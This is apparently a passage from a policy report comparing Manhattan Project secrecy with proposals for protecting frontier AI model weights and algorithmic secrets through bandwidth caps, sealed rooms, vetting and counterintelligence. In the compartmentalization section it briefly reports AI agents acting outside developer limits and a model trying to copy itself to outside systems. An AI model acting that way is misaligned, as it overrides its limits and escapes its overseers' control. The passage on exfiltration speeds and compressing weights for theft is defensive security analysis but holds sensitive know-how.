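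The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's main sites, is also offering federal land for AI data centres. In July 2025 it selected four sites, including the Oak Ridge reservation. SCSP's *AI-for-Science* calls for the department to lead a "Manhattan Project for the AI Era", citing its 17 national laboratories and its plans for data centres. Oak Ridge has a long history of guarded boundaries, but the researchers who know the most valuable secrets might not move to Tennessee.

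### The objection that it would invite attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued against a national AI project. They said rival states would see it being built and sabotage it before the United States could gain a lasting advantage. Nusca (2025) reported on the alarm over such a project in a Fortune newsletter, *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*.

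The project would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a single cluster of chips that draws 7.4 gigawatts. Harris and Harris estimate that 3 to 5 gigawatts could supply two to three million American homes, so Epoch AI's cluster would use about as much power as four to five million homes. Satellites can photograph the power stations and cooling equipment for a site that large. Groves could not hide Hanford from its neighbours either, but he concealed its purpose. Everybody knows what an AI data centre is for, so a modern project could not hope for the surprise that the Army wanted in 1945.

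Harris and Harris agree that the site would become "a magnet for sabotage", and they want it far from towns partly so that an attack would kill fewer bystanders. They also point out that sabotage can lead to theft. If an attacker destroyed the best-guarded data centre during a race with another country, the developers would have to either fall behind or move their work to a site that is easier to steal from.

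They answer the objection by saying that a private company close to the same result would face the same attacks with less protection. This is a fair argument for guarding existing campuses, since companies are building those anyway, but a weaker defence of their whole plan. They also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI work from the start, and accept that this carries "some escalation risk". A government could improve the defences of AI campuses without disrupting Chinese work.

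Other specialists emphasise deterrence, because no campus could withstand every attack by a major power. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security services the paper recommends, but they do not list a deterrence strategy among the recommendations that help their businesses.

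### Carrying out uranium and copying a file

To steal Oak Ridge's enriched uranium, a thief would have had to get it past the guards. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms, which took the plants months to make. Staff measured the material between stages, so a large theft would have left a noticeable shortage. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so it creates no such shortage.

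AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the largest weights files at several terabytes and calls copying them trivial for someone with unthrottled access. A 10-terabyte file, for example, is 80 trillion bits, so copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

At 1 megabit a second, a thousand times slower, the same copy takes 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years. For this reason, one of the main rules Thiergart and colleagues propose is to keep the weights in an isolated part of the network and use hardware to cap how fast data can leave it. An intruder who had taken over the software could not raise the cap, so it would slow the theft even if every other defence had failed and nobody had noticed.

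The cap is less secure than the arithmetic suggests because a thief could shrink the file by storing the weights less precisely, with some loss of quality. A copy a quarter of the size would get out in about eight months. The cap therefore has to allow for the smallest version worth stealing. Staff also need to watch how much data leaves, since a thief who used the whole connection would crowd out legitimate traffic.

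Selling the model is a bigger problem. One megabit a second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text, or roughly 20,000 English words, enough to send 2,000 people ten words a second each. That is plenty for a research staff but far too little for a public chatbot. Oak Ridge had no customers and sent its enriched uranium to a single laboratory. AI companies have investors who expect a return, and even Harris and Harris would have a national project sell some of its models to repay them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. They designed it mainly for a company that uses its best models internally for AI research.

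The cap also makes physical searches useful again. Ten terabytes fit on one hard drive. Under the draft rules, staff would have to use encrypted drives to move anything too big for the capped connection, so guards would have a physical object to look for, as at Oak Ridge. Searches work only if no copies exist elsewhere, and according to the talk *Security*, AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops.

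Capping bandwidth would not protect algorithmic secrets. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some unpublished methods could let a rival train leading models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such a method to another in ten minutes. A transcript of that explanation, about 9,000 characters, would pass through the 1-megabit connection in less than a tenth of a second, and the expert could also explain the method in person. Fuchs likewise needed only a few sheets of paper for the dimensions of the plutonium bomb.

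The ten-minute claim is plausible for some methods, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say others run to tens of thousands of lines of code. They add that a thief also needs enough computers, data and engineers to use a method, just as Soviet scientists with the American design still needed plutonium. An AI secret can also go out of date within weeks if someone else discovers it or finds something better, whereas the plutonium bomb design was still useful to the Soviet Union four years after Fuchs handed it over.

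### Fences and gates

Guarded fences probably helped keep Axis agents out of the District's sites, though Germany and Japan may never have known enough to try to get in. The fences did not protect against spies who had badges.

Thiergart and colleagues want much stricter barriers for the rooms where people or machines can reach the weights, adapted from the American government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling would form one continuous enclosure, normally without windows, and shielding would block radio signals. People would enter through paired doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. At least two of the most trusted employees would always have to be present, and one would escort any visitor. The two-person rule goes further than the badge checks at Los Alamos because it also limits what an authorised person can do alone.

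A foreign intelligence service could get past a campus's barriers by tampering with foreign-made equipment before it is installed. Harris and Harris report that most large transformer stations contain Chinese components that could help a saboteur. They also single out the small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power. These chips keep running when the server is off, and one Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of them.

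Groves worried mainly that suppliers might guess what they were helping to build, so the District divided up its orders. An AI developer has to worry about what a supplier might have added to the parts. Thiergart and colleagues recommend inspecting parts, testing a sample of the AI chips and buying from several suppliers where possible. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control everything from the mine to final installation. Moving that much manufacturing to friendly countries would take years, so for now inspection is the realistic choice, even though it won't catch everything.

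A company can search people as a condition of entering its buildings, but its authority ends at its property line. It cannot close a public highway, as the Army did at Oak Ridge, or lawfully jam or shoot down a drone overhead. The permits and power contracts it needs can also leave public records of where its equipment is.

An AI campus that generated its own electricity would be less exposed to a distant fault like the balloon strike that stopped Hanford's reactors, though it would still need fuel from outside. Harris and Harris say the cheap attack they learned about could be blocked for a few hundred thousand dollars. If they are right, that protection is an obvious purchase for a site worth billions.

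### A closed town

At Los Alamos the District restricted where residents could go and whom they could meet, and in return let scientists speak freely inside. Some specialists would bring back many of these restrictions. To protect the most sensitive algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work at level 5. Harris and Harris want research to move out of cities, where microphones that pick up speech from a distance are easier to hide.

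AI researchers seldom need to be near the machines. Los Alamos scientists had to handle plutonium and explosives, but a researcher in San Francisco can run an experiment at a data centre a thousand miles away. A closed town around the campus would mostly isolate guards and technicians, and the people who know the algorithmic secrets would live outside it. The cases against Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan both arose away from the data centres.

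Thiergart and colleagues propose the more practical option of letting a company keep an office in San Francisco, provided that any room connected to the protected network meets the same standards as the data centre and that encrypted links join the two. Researchers would work in sealed rooms and live where they liked. This protects screens, documents and conversations at work, but does not affect whom employees meet afterwards.

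Recruitment is another obstacle. Harris and Harris believe that many of the best researchers regard their work as a calling and would accept a remote site and close surveillance, though they concede that some would refuse. Los Alamos recruited during a world war, and many of its technicians were soldiers whom the Army assigned there. An AI company can require staff to live on site, but it cannot keep them there or control whom they befriend. Its researchers can resign and join a competitor, and California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable.

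Even the Army could not close Los Alamos completely, since Fuchs and David Greenglass both met Harry Gold outside it. Isolating a campus would reduce careless talk and make strangers easier to notice, but it would do much less to stop an employee who had already decided to meet a handler. On this evidence, isolation is hard to justify for a private company.

### Compartmentalization

The District's need-to-know rule worked best where jobs were narrow. The women who operated the Y-12 controls knew little they could reveal, and Greenglass could describe the parts he machined but not the physics behind them.

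Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. At level 2, they would share sensitive research with fewer teams. At level 3, they would define compartments, list who may enter each one and monitor what passes between them. From level 4, encryption would enforce the boundaries, so that even an administrator in one compartment could not read files in another. Groves relied on supervisors and locked safes to enforce his compartments, and night patrols at Los Alamos often found papers left out.

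An AI campus has far fewer operators than the 82,000 people who worked at Oak Ridge, and most of them can maintain power, cooling and servers without seeing any research. Keeping the research from them is easy but protects little, because the valuable knowledge belongs to the researchers, who are more like the scientists at Los Alamos. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which makes the level 5 rule against working in two top compartments particularly hard to apply.

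Wartime experience gives reason for caution about withholding information from staff. The Oak Ridge staff who did not know how neutrons behaved in water had stored uranium dangerously. People who test an AI model for dangerous behaviour may likewise need to know how colleagues trained it, and a company that kept this from them could miss a fault. Harris and Harris want project leaders to hear directly from researchers who study how to control AI, without managers filtering what they say.

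Access rules also have to cover AI tools, which can carry information across the boundaries. An assistant with access to all of a company's code might answer a question with material the person asking is not allowed to see. In 2026 AI agents have also acted outside the limits their developers set, and Thiergart and colleagues classify a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as another kind of insider threat.

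The law gives private employers wide freedom to decide who sees their secrets, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to the government in order to report a suspected crime. That exception is useful because a company's own managers may be the ones breaking the rules.

Need-to-know rules do not stop a spy whose job requires access to the secrets. Ding's job entitled him to the files he stole, and George Koval's radiation checks took him all over Oak Ridge. Thiergart and colleagues offer a partial solution for model weights. They would require two people to approve any important operation on the file, so that no single employee could move it. The Manhattan District could not have protected ideas this way, because a spy could memorise them.

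### Clearance

The District investigated many people, but its checks were often brief, and it accepted Britain's assurance about Fuchs. A modern company could, in principle, do better. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of trust, with vetting that ranges from basic checks to interviews with the applicant and references. Monitoring would become more intensive with each grade, so scrutiny would continue after hiring.

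They call this the closest a private employer can get to a government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough for level 5. A company cannot look up an applicant in the files of the FBI or a foreign security service. Gekker and colleagues also say government and industry need to work together to develop vetting for access to sensitive AI work. Harris and Harris think the government's process is too slow and overlooks useful public information. They would let private firms do the checks and give the results official standing through an executive order.

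Many of the people who would need vetting come from abroad. One unnamed senior researcher estimated, in comments to Harris and Harris, that "well over 50%" of researchers at leading companies were foreign-born and that a large share of employees were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris also describe Chinese officials threatening relatives in China to make people abroad, including some American citizens of Chinese origin, provide information. They still want talented foreigners to be cleared and hired, and would expand a programme that lets national laboratories give some of them limited access.

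A birthplace rule would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but it would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and Emilio Segrè. Investigators would learn more by asking whether a foreign government could pressure a person, for example by threatening relatives. They have to verify the facts independently, because Koval hid that he had a wife and parents in the Soviet Union.

American law also limits how employers can act on their suspicions. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by national origin, and immigration law generally prevents employers from rejecting permanent residents because they aren't citizens. A 1988 law bars most private employers from screening applicants with lie detectors. The Civil Rights Act makes an exception for jobs that require a clearance under a federal statute or executive order. This exception helps explain why Harris and Harris want an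 executive order, which they say would also protect companies from lawsuits over wrongful dismissal. An order could also make it easier to dismiss people unfairly, so it would need a way to appeal.

Better vetting would have had a good chance of stopping Koval and an even better chance of raising questions about Fuchs. It would probably have missed Theodore Hall, who was a teenager with little history to investigate. Ding began copying files three years after Google hired him, by which time an initial check would have been out of date.

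### Counterintelligence

The Army and the FBI broke up the Soviet contacts at Berkeley and Chicago by following people, bugging homes and searching hotel rooms. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes John Lansdale's organisation as mixing open security with half-secret surveillance. Its author thinks the Army should also keep foreign intelligence out of a new project.

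Companies have some good substitutes for wartime surveillance, because most research now happens on computers that they own. Software can learn an employee's normal pattern of work and flag a sudden change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest giving suspected leakers slightly different false information and seeing which version gets out. They propose compulsory holidays too, since a fraud that needs daily attention may come to light while the person running it is away. Employees in sensitive jobs would report certain relationships, as people with government clearances do.

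A company may monitor its own laptops, but it cannot listen to a private conversation at an employee's home. An employer who bugged its staff could face the same charge as Alfozan, under the federal law against intercepting speech. A company also cannot send a suspect to a remote base, as the Army did with Clarence Hiskey, and anyone it dismissed would still know what they had learned.

Google's delay in finding Ding's uploads would be easier to fix than any of the wartime failures, because the evidence was in the company's own files. Faster searches would not help catch an employee who copied nothing and told a handler what they knew in person.

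The government could help most with such cases. The wartime spies were discovered mostly through decrypted Soviet cables, defectors and couriers. A private company has no codebreakers and no agents abroad, so it would probably never learn that an employee's name had appeared in a foreign service's messages. Harris and Harris say AI companies do not receive regular intelligence about the threats they face, and want the government to provide it and to declassify useful information quickly. The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance.

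Sharing intelligence can expose how it was obtained. American officials let Hall go partly because a trial would have exposed Venona, and an agency today might hesitate to warn a company for a similar reason. A company would need a few staff with security clearances who could receive a warning and limit the suspect's access without explaining why. Sharing intelligence is probably the most useful of the changes that need government help, and it does not require a fence or a national project.

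### Censorship

Byron Price's voluntary code kept atomic energy mostly out of the American press, which helped hide the project from the public and perhaps from Germany. Military censors read the mail at Los Alamos, but they never saw Fuchs's reports.

An AI company can review what its employees publish and say on social media, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest at level 4. It cannot open their personal mail, which is a federal crime, or tell journalists what to print. The government has little more power over the press. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. That suit relied on a law on atomic secrets, and no equivalent law covers methods for training AI.

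Spending would be even harder to keep secret. Groves at first hid the project's costs in the Army's engineering budget, but publicly traded companies must publish their accounts. Harris and Harris add that municipal records could reveal sensitive details of a site, which is one reason they favor building far from cities.

AI labs can still withhold research papers, but suddenly stopping publication can alert a rival, as it alerted Georgy Flerov to the wartime work on fission. Rivals can also discover AI methods on their own. Harris and Harris say that the Chinese company DeepSeek published three fairly simple techniques that cut the computing it needed by a factor of more than ten.

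Customers can learn some secrets by using the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Outsiders could see that the idea worked and set about reproducing it, even without knowing the training method. Hiroshima helped the Soviet Union in the same way, by showing publicly that an atomic bomb would work.
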